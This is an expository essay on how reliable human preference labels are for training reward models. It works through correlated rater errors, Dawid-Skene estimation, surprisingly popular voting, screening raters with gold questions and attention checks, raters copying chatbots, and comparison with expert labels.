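If 20% of pairs are misleading, a rater who is right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 10% of misleading ones has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. As more such raters join the panel, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on ordinary pairs and wrong on misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80%.

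Requiring unanimity doesn't help much either. Three raters are unanimously right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 on an ordinary pair and 0.1³ = 0.001 on a misleading pair. They are unanimous, rightly or wrongly, on 73% of pairs of each type, so a unanimous verdict is right with probability (0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.001) / 0.73, or 79.9%. Discarding every pair on which the raters disagree would remove more than a quarter of the data and improve accuracy by less than two percentage points over a simple majority vote.

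The independence assumption fails here because a mistake by one rater is a sign that the pair is misleading. Each rater is wrong 26% of the time, but if Nina is wrong on a pair, Omar has a 65% chance of being wrong too.

The two columns match in every row that a builder could calculate without knowing the correct answers. In both, each rater independently picks one particular response with probability 0.9. That response is always correct in the left column, but only 80% of the time in the right. Because the pattern of votes is the same, adding raters or using a better statistic based only on votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

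How much this matters depends on how often the cue misleads raters. If it misled them on 2% of pairs instead of 20%, a large panel would be right about 98% of the time, nearly as often as independence implies, but kappa would still be 0.64. High agreement can therefore accompany excellent labels, but builders need another way to find out how often their raters are misled. The remaining errors are also systematic, so a reward model could learn the cue from them.

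### Why independence fails without communication

Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the failure of independence to common causes. For example, a government might ask its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and stop them from talking to one another. Their votes will still be linked if they all read the same misleading figures on the health of banks or interpret the figures with the same faulty theory. Weather that gives them all headaches would also link their votes. Raters are in a similar position because they see the same two responses and the same instructions.

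They propose treating votes as independent only after holding constant everything that influences more than one voter. They call these shared influences the *problem*. The probability that a voter is right then depends on the problem. In the example, it is 0.9 for ordinary pairs and 0.1 for misleading ones.

They also replace the assumption that voters are right more often than not. Their version requires each probability of being right above one half, such as 0.9, to be at least as common across problems as the probability equally far below one half, such as 0.1. Larger groups are then still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that voters find easy, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. With 80% easy problems and 20% difficult ones, the limit is 80%, as in the table.

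Without that requirement, adding voters can make the majority less accurate. In one of their cases, half the problems are easy, and each voter has a 99% chance of getting them right. The other half are slightly too hard, and each voter has a 49% chance. The average voter is right 74% of the time, the same as in the misleading-cue example. A small group's majority is right about three quarters of the time, but a very large group's majority is right only half the time, because it is nearly always wrong on the harder problems.

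A builder who already has a decent-sized panel of raters will therefore gain little from enlarging it. To raise the limit on the panel's accuracy, the builder has to turn difficult pairs into easy ones, for instance by giving raters better instructions, letting them look up facts or hiring people who know the subject. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly argue that educating voters matters more than Condorcet's original theorem suggests.

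### Estimating accuracy from the labels: the Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting gives every rater equal weight, which wastes information if some are more accurate than others. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key. They studied medical records, where the true value of an entry may never be known.

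If labels are balanced, errors are independent, and raters do better than chance, agreement among three raters is enough to estimate each one's accuracy without knowing the correct labels. Under these assumptions, the kappa between two raters who are right with probabilities p and q is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A single kappa can't separate p from q. A value of 0.48 could come from one rater at 90% and another at 80%, or from two at about 85%. Three raters give three pairwise kappas, which can be solved for the three accuracies.

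Now add a third rater, Pia. Suppose kappa is 0.48 for Nina and Omar, 0.32 for Nina and Pia, and 0.24 for Omar and Pia. If we multiply the two values that involve Nina and divide by the one that doesn't, Omar's and Pia's terms cancel:

(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Nina's accuracy is therefore 90%, or 10% if we take the other root. The same calculation gives 80% for Omar and 70% for Pia.

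The Dawid-Skene model extends this idea to any number of raters and labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, explains that the model gives each item a hidden true label and each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label for each possible true label. The matrix can therefore represent a rater who favors one label. Suppose a rater picks the left response in 95% of the pairs where it is better and in 45% of the pairs where it is worse. This rater's vote for the left response is weak evidence that it is better, with odds of about 2 to 1, but a vote for the right response is strong evidence, with odds of 11 to 1.

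McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, describe the procedure:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater gave each response to items with each true label. The counts provide the confusion matrices. Also count how common each true label is.
3. Use these rates to calculate new probabilities for each item's true label. For each candidate label, multiply how common it is by the probability that each rater would have responded as they did if it were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
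4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose Nina chooses A on a pair while Omar and Pia choose B. With the accuracies above, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056, so the model gives B a probability of only 51%. A majority vote would also have recorded B, but without showing that A and B were almost equally likely to be correct. If Omar's accuracy were 70%, like Pia's, the model would give A a probability of 62%.

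The 1979 procedure came without a proof that the labels determine the raters' error rates or that repeating its steps leads to those rates. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), later researchers proved that the labels do determine the error rates in special cases, including the "one coin" model, in which a rater is equally accurate whatever the true label. The question was still open for extensions that add the difficulty of each item.

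How much Dawid-Skene improves on majority voting depends on the task. McCluskey and colleagues compared the two methods using simulated workers of varying skill. When workers' accuracy ranged from roughly chance level up to 80%, Dawid-Skene did significantly better in 59 of 420 settings. Most of those 59 had only two or three possible labels, which is encouraging for preference data, but only four had eight workers or fewer, and preference datasets often have three to five raters per pair. With more accurate workers, Dawid-Skene did significantly better in only 5 of 70 settings, and some of those results may be luck, since three or four of 70 tests would reach significance by chance. Majority voting was never clearly the best method.

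These simulations don't test for shared error, because the program picked each worker's mistakes at random. Under the model, raters' responses are independent once we know the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and says the model simplifies reality but has proved very useful.

With the misleading cue, majority voting in step 1 gives the wrong label to nearly every misleading pair. Step 2 then counts raters who followed the cue as correct, so it estimates their accuracy at about 90% when it is actually 74%. Step 3 confirms the wrong labels. When three such raters agree, the model estimates a 99.9% probability that they are right, but the true probability is 79.9%.

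Suppose we add an expert who ignores the cue and has a 90% chance of being right on any pair. If the rest of the panel is large, the expert matches the consensus on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 10% of misleading ones, so the model estimates the expert's accuracy at 74%. It has swapped the expert's accuracy with that of the other raters, and it will give the best rater's votes the least weight. Any system that scores raters by how well they match the majority would underrate an expert in the same way.

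### The surprisingly popular answer

One way to find a correct minority is to ask raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this approach in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and people who say no also predict many yes votes because they tend to know that others will be fooled. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

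The theory behind this compares two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it is not. Suppose 90% of people would say yes in the first world and 60% in the second. People know both percentages but not which world they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. In a large sample, the share who say yes will be close to 60%. This is below the average prediction, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital.

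Prelec and colleagues also showed that votes and confidence are not enough to identify the correct answer, even when respondents are perfectly rational. They built one model of the Philadelphia question and another of the question "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?", whose correct answer is yes.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
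| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no rule based on votes and confidence could get both questions right. (The predictions in the table follow from the probabilities in the two models.)

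In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the one study that used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Predictions in that study mostly fell between 40% and 60%, so the method had few chances to overturn a majority. If people find predicting too hard and just say 50%, the result moves towards that of an ordinary vote.

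The art study suggests how the method might help with professional raters. The average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared assumption once per person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by calling a work expensive once about 25% of the panel voted that way.

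The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Respondents must answer honestly and share an accurate sense of how people would vote in each possible world. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) describes the method as certain to find the correct answer only as the number of respondents approaches infinity. Above all, the truth must affect the votes. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the evidence available to respondents is misleading, the method may select a wrong answer that fits it.

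Suppose 100 raters judge the same paracetamol pair. Eighty choose the dangerous Response 1 and predict that 95% will do the same, while 20 know about cold remedies, choose Response 2 and predict that 85% will choose Response 1. The average prediction for Response 1 is 93%, but only 80% choose it, so the method correctly selects Response 2. But if all the raters miss the error, as the original five did, Response 1 gets 100% of the votes. No prediction can exceed that, so the method can't select Response 2. A few accidental votes for Response 2 wouldn't help, because those raters wouldn't know that the others had missed the error.

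For the goldfish poems, the method could produce the wrong label if the goal is to record what most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer the rhyming poem but they expect 70% to do so, the surprisingly popular choice is the other poem.

Preference data often contains more than two responses to the same prompt. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extended the surprisingly popular method to rankings. The original version would require each person to predict how common every possible ranking will be, which means 120 predictions for five responses. The extension asks only for votes and predictions about order. Even so, a builder would have to ask an extra question about each item and recruit far more than the usual three to five raters.

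### Separating the sources of error

Harvey and colleagues argued that labelling is a form of measurement. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn a similar idea into a statistical model, which divides the variation in labels into four parts:

- *Item difficulty* makes an item harder for everyone.
- *Annotator tendencies* are stable differences between people, such as expertise or a habit of favouring one label.
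- *Situational noise* covers passing conditions such as tiredness or distraction.
- *Interpretation* covers stable differences in what people take the correct label to be.

The model adds up the effects of difficulty, tendencies and noise to get the odds that a rater gives the correct label. A misleading cue would count as item difficulty, because it lowers everyone's odds on the same pairs. In the example, the cue changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of the correct label to 9 to 1 against it.

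Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 items from VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators explained each label, and two months later they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it.

Chew and colleagues analysed the data under two definitions of error. When error meant departing from the group's consensus, most of the explained variation was between items, with a standard deviation (in log odds) of 0.74 for items and 0.30 for annotators. When error meant that annotators later rejected their own explanation, most of it was between annotators, with 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Particular annotators were also consistently more or less likely to accept each other's reasoning. The researchers concluded that disagreement in this dataset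 reflected stable differences between people more than shared difficulty with hard items.

Clearer instructions may help if most variation in the labels is between items, but if most is between people, a single consensus label may hide legitimate differences. However, four annotators are too few to measure differences between people very precisely. The estimate of situational noise is even weaker, because it compares two ways of scoring the same label rather than labels from two sessions.

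The model is also less helpful when agreement is high. The "correct" label in the first analysis was the one whose explanations annotators accepted most often, so it was also a kind of consensus. Chew and colleagues concede that annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences, or because they learned from the same guidelines.

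If we applied that analysis to the misleading-cue example, it would use the wrong majority answer as the standard on nearly all the misleading pairs. About 90% of labels would match that answer, as on the ordinary pairs, so the model would estimate that the misleading pairs are no harder than the rest. If expert labels were the standard instead, the same calculation would show that 90% of the raters' labels on the misleading pairs were wrong.

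## Experiments on screening raters

Votes alone can't show whether raters share an error. A screening test adds outside information because the researchers already know how a good rater should respond. The amount of information it adds depends on what raters have to do to pass.

### What passing a screen shows

An attention check, often an instruction such as "select the second response" inside an ordinary task, tests only effort, but removing careless raters is still worthwhile. Suppose 30% of raters click at random and the rest are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The average rater is then right on 78% of pairs, and two raters agree on 66% (a kappa of 0.31). If an attention check removes all the random clickers, accuracy rises to 90% and agreement to 82% (a kappa of 0.64), so in this case the higher agreement does reflect better labels.

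Now suppose a misleading cue fools the attentive raters on a fifth of pairs, as in the earlier example. The same check raises kappa by the same amount, from 0.31 to 0.64, but accuracy rises only from 67% to 74%, because the check removes carelessness but not the error that the attentive raters share.

A gold question tests competence only on similar items. A rater who can spot a wrong sum may know nothing about drug interactions. Showing a rater the same item twice needs no answer key, so it also works for matters of taste, but a rater who misses the paracetamol error both times would pass.

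### A pass mark of nine out of ten

Suppose a company gives each applicant ten gold questions and accepts anyone who gets at least nine right. If an applicant has probability p of getting each question right, the chance of passing is:

p¹⁰ + 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance of ten correct answers. The second is the chance of exactly one mistake, which could fall on any of the ten questions. An applicant with 90% accuracy passes 74% of the time, and one with 75% accuracy passes 24% of the time. One who answers by tossing a coin passes about 1% of the time.

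This screen is good at removing people who guess, but it passes many mediocre raters and rejects a quarter of the good ones. The result also depends on who applies. If applicants are split evenly between 75% and 90% accuracy, the weaker group makes up a quarter of those who pass, and average accuracy rises from 82.5% to 86%. If the weaker group makes up 80% of applicants, it makes up 57% of those who pass, and average accuracy rises only from 78% to 81%.

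A longer test separates the groups much better. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 85, about 96% of the stronger applicants and about 1% of the weaker ones would pass.

A longer test doesn't help if it leaves out the misleading pairs. If all ten gold questions are ordinary pairs, a rater who is right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 10% of misleading ones passes 74% of the time, as often as a rater who is right on 90% of both. If the company drew the ten questions at random from the real pairs, a fifth of which are misleading, and had a correct answer key, the first rater would pass only 22% of the time.

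The answer key matters just as much. Suppose the company took its key from an earlier majority vote by misled raters, so the key is wrong on every misleading pair. New raters who fall for the same cue would pass 74% of the time, while an expert who is right on 90% of all pairs would pass 22%.

### Finding 12 workers among 200

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) built a complete process for screening Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge computer-written summaries, then compared the successful workers with experts. Like preference labelling, this task requires close reading and judgements that have no ready answer key.

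The 200 workers who took part had to be in the United States and have completed more than 1,000 approved tasks. They also needed an approval rate of at least 99%, meaning that earlier clients had rejected almost none of their work.

The researchers began with a qualification task. Each worker studied definitions and worked examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and then judged one summary of each of three documents. Workers answered yes or no on six qualities, including grammar, coherence and faithfulness to the document. The researchers compared these answers with their own, so the items served as gold questions. The last document came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

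Workers who made no more than one mistake went on to an endurance task that took about an hour. It had ten batches of four summaries, and workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it captured the most important information. Anyone who finished passed, whatever scores they gave.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 (69%) |
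| Made at most one mistake on the gold questions | 26 (13%) |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 (6%) |

Excluding the workers who failed the attention check reduced noise, raising the average alpha on the qualification task from 0.25 to 0.41. But 112 of the 138 workers who passed made two or more mistakes on the gold questions, so passing the check was a poor guide to whether someone would match the researchers' answers.

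Some of those 112 may have been good raters. If all 18 yes-or-no answers counted, someone who matched the key 90% of the time would have had a 55% chance of failing. The key also involved judgement, because people can reasonably disagree about which information in an article is most important.

Passing a screening test may not predict later effort. One worker passed the attention check and made only one mistake on the gold questions, but then agreed poorly with the others on the endurance task. According to the activity log, this worker submitted most batches in less time than an average person would need to read the article. Removing this worker raised the group's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454.

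For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the endurance task to three researchers in the field who had not worked on the study. The researchers' alpha was 0.201, about half that of the screened workers. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the process can find high-quality workers. The screened workers could also have agreed more because the process had kept only people who matched one particular set of answers. The endurance task had no answer key, so the comparison can't show which group judged the summaries better.

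### Strong agreement, unknown accuracy

The screened workers then did the reference-based task they had been recruited for, which was to judge summaries against a reference summary. Each of the 30 batches contained one reference summary and four candidate summaries. Workers scored from 1 to 5 how much of each candidate's information appeared in the reference, and how much of the reference's information appeared in the candidate. Eight of the 12 workers completed all 240 scores within a week.

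Zhang and colleagues also gave the same task to 276 Mechanical Turk workers who met the basic requirements but had not gone through the screen, and to eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find reliable raters.

| Group | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Screened workers | 0.534 |
| CloudResearch workers | 0.513 |
| Unscreened workers | 0.080 |
| Unscreened workers, using the median score of each group of five | 0.188 |
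| Unscreened workers kept by a statistical filter, loosest setting | 0.380 |
| Unscreened workers kept by the filter, strictest setting | 0.754 |

Agreement was 0.534 among screened workers and 0.080 among unscreened workers, which is strong evidence that screening raised agreement. The unscreened workers agreed barely more than chance would predict, despite a 99% approval rate and 1,000 completed tasks. Practice may account for part of the difference, because each screened worker completed 30 batches and each unscreened worker only about two.

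The last two rows show that a filter can easily produce a high alpha. The filter, called MACE, estimates each worker's competence from the labels themselves, much as the Dawid-Skene model does. Its strictest setting gave the highest alpha in the study, 0.754, which by the usual convention is high enough for tentative conclusions. But that setting kept only 7.6% of workers, left 12 of the 30 batches with no labels, and left an average of 1.2 workers on each of the others. The alpha was therefore computed from only the few batches that at least two of the remaining workers had labeled.

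To measure accuracy, the researchers sampled 50 questions and treated a group of experts' median score as correct. They used Spearman's correlation to compare it with each crowd group's median score and with scores from three AI models. The correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Source of scores | Correlation with experts | 95% interval |
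|---|---|---|
| Screened workers | 0.03 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| Unscreened workers kept by MACE | 0.10 | −0.56 to 0.69 |
| CloudResearch workers | 0.08 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.96 |

The correlation of 0.03 is only weak evidence against the screened workers, because the interval around it runs from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. With 50 independent items, we would expect an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31. The published interval is as wide as we would expect from about ten items.

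The appendix explains some of the interval's width. The researchers drew 50 times from only 30 batches, so some batches came up more than once, and each time they picked one of the batch's eight questions. A draw like this reaches about 25 different batches on average. Questions about the same reference summary aren't fully independent, so 50 of them carry less information than 50 questions about separate texts. They still carry as much as well over ten independent questions, and the researchers don't state how they calculated the interval, so part of the width remains unexplained. They had also chosen the sample size for a different purpose, to detect a 20% advantage in correctness over the MACE group.

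The experts were an imperfect standard too, with an alpha of 0.52, almost the same as the screened workers' alpha on the full task. Disagreement among experts makes their median less precise and lowers the correlation that any other group can reach with it. But this can't fully explain the low correlation, because GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the same medians.

Individual items show how two groups of workers can share an error. On one item, raters judged how much of the candidate "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight" appeared in a reference about how rarely some chief executives speak in public. The experts' median was 1 (almost nothing), while the screened workers and the CloudResearch workers both had a median of 5 (everything). On another item, about a delayed inquiry into a company takeover, the screened workers and the experts both gave 5. Two items are too few to establish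 which pattern was more common.

The screened workers' scores correlated significantly with those of the separately recruited CloudResearch workers. Shared error would produce agreement between crowds without visible agreement with experts, but the intervals are so wide that chance in sampling could also produce it.

The study therefore didn't establish whether the screened workers tracked expert judgement. The data are consistent with a true correlation of 0.5, and also with zero. About 100 independent items would have narrowed the interval to roughly 0.2 on either side of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues write that high agreement did not guarantee correctness, and they suggest adding a separate check of correctness to the endurance stage.

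### Realistic gold questions against instructed checks

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested ways of screening raters on actual preference labels. They argue that a good gold question needs an unambiguous answer and should look like the rest of the work. If attentive people would split evenly on a question, researchers can't tell a thoughtful answer from a random one. If the question is obviously a test, raters can answer it carefully and rush everything else.

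Ninety people on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, each received nine pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and were asked to choose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

For 45 of the raters, the two test pairs were ordinary pairs with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt that identified the pair as an attention check and gave the response to select. The researchers then measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

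| Type of test | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

With both types of gold question, people who passed did better on the remaining pairs than people who failed, which supports screening. This gap was larger for realistic gold questions, so Liu and colleagues concluded that they were better at identifying good raters.

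The evidence for that second conclusion is weak. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, less than a third of one question per rater. With 45 people in each condition and seven questions each, random variation in individual answers alone gives that difference a standard error of at least about 5 points. The advantage may be real, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

A developer may also care more about how accurate the remaining raters are than about the gap between those who pass and those who fail. Raters who passed the realistic test were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 90.3% for those who passed the instructed test. The gaps differ mostly because of the raters who failed, and even they were right on more than 80% of pairs.

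The researchers may have weakened the instructed check by assigning the required answer at random, because the added sentence could then tell raters to choose the more harmful response. In one pair, a user asks how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the check required raters to select the response that explains how. A rater who skimmed the prompt but compared the responses carefully would have chosen the safer one and failed the check.

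The experiment measured "accuracy" as agreement with the dataset's existing labels on seven pairs where a reward model gave that label a probability above 0.9. These pairs were fairly easy, since the model already agreed with the earlier human labels. The results show that screening helps to predict performance on such pairs, but they don't cover pairs where raters are likely to make a plausible mistake.

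Two test questions are also far fewer than Liu and colleagues recommend. They suggest a few tens, or up to a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set. A rater who answers 75% of test questions correctly would get both right 56% of the time.

Their theory suggests that even a long test is less precise than it looks when raters respond to incentives. In ordinary statistics, if a rater's effort is fixed and well above the pass mark, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the test gets longer. But a rater who wants the bonus for the least effort has a reason to ease off as the test becomes more precise, and will settle close to the pass mark, where a little luck decides the result.

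To keep raters at the effort it wants, the company has to set the pass mark close to that level. In the paper's model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. In the model, raters know how effort affects their chance of a bonus and choose their effort accordingly, but real raters may do so only roughly.

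### When a reward model picks the gold questions

Writing dozens of gold questions by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues propose selecting them automatically. A trained reward model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first response in each unlabelled pair. The pairs whose probabilities are furthest from 50% become the gold questions. The two test pairs in the Prolific experiment both had probabilities above 99.99%, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means a gap of more than 9 points between the two responses' scores.

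In support of this method, the paper shows that on most of six preference datasets, one reward model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that confident predictions usually match existing labels, but those labels are not always human judgements. GPT-4 produced the labels in one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback.

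Choosing gold questions because their answers are certain produces easy questions. Suppose two raters are both right on 98% of easy pairs, but one is right on 90% of hard pairs and the other on 60%. Each would have a 98% chance of getting at least nine out of ten easy gold questions right. Like an attention check, the test would catch raters who weren't reading, but it would miss the difference in these two raters' accuracy on hard pairs.

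This conflicts with the principle that gold questions should resemble the rest of the work. The selected pairs have the same format as the others, so raters can't easily spot them, but they are easier on average. A rater's score on them will therefore overstate their accuracy on the full dataset.

A more serious problem arises when the reward model assigns a high probability to the wrong preference. It was trained on earlier preference labels, so if those raters favoured a confident tone over a correct warning, the model may have learned to do the same, and could rate the dangerous paracetamol answer as almost certainly better. If that pair became a gold question, the screen would reject the pharmacist and keep the raters who missed the error. The new labels would then agree with the old ones, and a reward model trained on them would assign the wrong preference an even higher probability.

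Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the model's selection before anyone uses it. This would catch wrong answers if the experts judged each pair without seeing the model's choice, but it would not make the questions harder. To test raters on hard pairs, the experts would also have to label some pairs on which the model was unsure and drop those on which they could not agree.

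### How a consistency screen changes the majority

Screening raters can also change the labels by changing whose views are counted. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, one of the two datasets they analyse. Raters in PluriHarms scored the harmfulness of single prompts from 0 to 100, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to choices between two responses.

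The researchers measured each rater's consistency by theme. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they divided the variance of the scores within that theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, and a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio.

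The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. To test the effect on small panels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce the headline figure of 18.6%.

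Ghafouri and colleagues think the result suggests that inconsistent raters bias labels towards permissiveness. That is possible, but raters may score better on the measure partly because they rate severely. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from mild to extreme. A rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has much higher variance within the theme than one who scores them all between 95 and 100. A screen based on this ratio could remove the first rater and keep the second, even though the first may have read more carefully.

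The result shows that the choice of screen can change a substantial share of labels. The experiment couldn't establish whether the labels improved, because it had no independent standard for which majority was right on the flipped prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering this way would produce a better reward model.

Repeated items avoid the problem with themes, because a careful rater has no good reason to score the same prompt very differently the second time. The paper recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even at 8%, a rater would have to label nearly 190 items to provide 15 repeats, so the method can't assess people who do only a few tasks.

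Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and the other traits they examined explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. Developers therefore can't avoid screening individual raters by recruiting from groups they expect to be consistent.

### Screening for a shared taste

Gold questions can select raters even more strongly if some of the answers depend on taste. Suppose 60% of raters like short responses and 40% like detailed ones. When a short response is paired with a detailed one, each rater chooses their preferred style 90% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters then agree on 51% of these pairs, which is close to chance.

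Suppose a researcher who likes short responses writes ten such gold questions and sets a pass mark of nine. The screen passes 74% of the raters who share the researcher's taste and almost nobody else. Raters who pass agree 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. The screen hasn't made any rater more careful or knowledgeable. It has removed 40% of the public's views, which makes the rest look like a near-consensus.

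That is acceptable if the raters stand in for the designers, as in Coyne's extension model, but labels meant to represent users in general become wrong while looking more reliable. A real test would mix questions of taste and fact, so the effect would usually be weaker than in this example and harder to notice.

A developer can reduce the risk by using gold questions only for errors that anyone would acknowledge once they were pointed out, and by checking whether pass rates differ between groups of users whose views the labels should represent.

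### Raters who ask an AI system

All of these screens depend on raters making the judgements themselves. A rater could paste each pair into a chatbot and copy its choice. A capable chatbot can follow an instructed check and answer an easy gold question, so a rater who relies on one may pass more reliably than a tired person working alone. NVIDIA prohibits the use of AI tools in its preference data, but this rule is hard to enforce when people work at home.

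Copying a language model's scores may even make a rater's labels more accurate. In the study of summaries, GPT-4's scores followed the experts' far more closely than the screened workers' scores appeared to, so a worker who secretly used GPT-4 might have looked like an excellent recruit. Zhang and colleagues estimated that getting all 240 scores from GPT-4 would have cost 32 cents.

Raters who copy the same chatbot are not judging independently. If three out of five do this, the chatbot's answer becomes the majority label for every pair. The dataset then appears to contain five human judgements per pair, although one AI system determined all of its consensus labels.

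Occasionally copying a chatbot can also do harm. Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time on their own, with independent errors, and the chatbot is right 85% of the time. Each rater copies the chatbot on a random 40% of pairs.

| | No copying | Copying on 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 75% | 79% |
| Agreement between two raters | 62.5% | 70.9% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.42 |
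| Accuracy of a majority of five | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy of a very large panel's majority | Nearly 100% | 85% |

Each rater is more accurate and agreement is higher, but the consensus is slightly less accurate. When the chatbot is wrong, it leads several raters to the same wrong answer. A builder who saw the kappa of 0.42 and assumed that raters' errors were independent would estimate that the majority of five raters was right 96% of the time.

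The outcome depends on these numbers. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, copying would improve the consensus of five as well. But the developer would then do better to use the chatbot openly, as one of several identified sources, and have raters judge only the pairs where its answer is in doubt.

Agreement statistics can't detect raters who copy a chatbot's answers, because copying raises agreement. Activity logs may help. The log used to identify the rushed worker in the study of summaries would also catch someone who pasted a pair into a chatbot and submitted its answer at once, though not someone who waited a few minutes first. A developer could also run popular chatbots on the same pairs and look for raters who match one of them unusually often. The most informative matches would be on pairs where experts have found the chatbot wrong, because a rater who is good at the job has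 no reason to repeat its mistakes.

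## Crowd and expert labels compared on the same items

Comparing crowd labels with expert labels can test raters on items whose answers the researchers don't already know, which gold questions can't do. Crowd raters and experts label the same items without seeing each other's choices, and researchers count how often the labels match. This can expose a mistake that every crowd rater makes, as long as the experts don't make it too.

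### How closely a crowd should match experts

Experts also make mistakes, so even a perfect crowd rater wouldn't match them every time. The usual yardstick is how often two experts match each other. If errors are independent, two raters with accuracies p and q match with probability:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, and a crowd rater who is right 80% of the time agrees with one of those experts on 74%. The crowd rater's agreement rate is 26 points below perfect agreement but only 8 points below the rate between the two experts.

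Comparing crowd labels with expert labels can distinguish the two cases that looked identical in the misleading-cue example. An expert who ignores the cue and is right 90% of the time would match the uniformly accurate raters on 82% of pairs and the misled raters on 69%.

A crowd's consensus label has an advantage over a single expert's label because voting reduces random mistakes. If five crowd raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time and agrees on 85% of pairs with an expert who is right 90% of the time. Two such experts agree with each other on only 82% of pairs, even though each is more accurate than any of the crowd raters. This advantage applies when a developer keeps only consensus labels, but not when a dataset has one crowd rater per pair.

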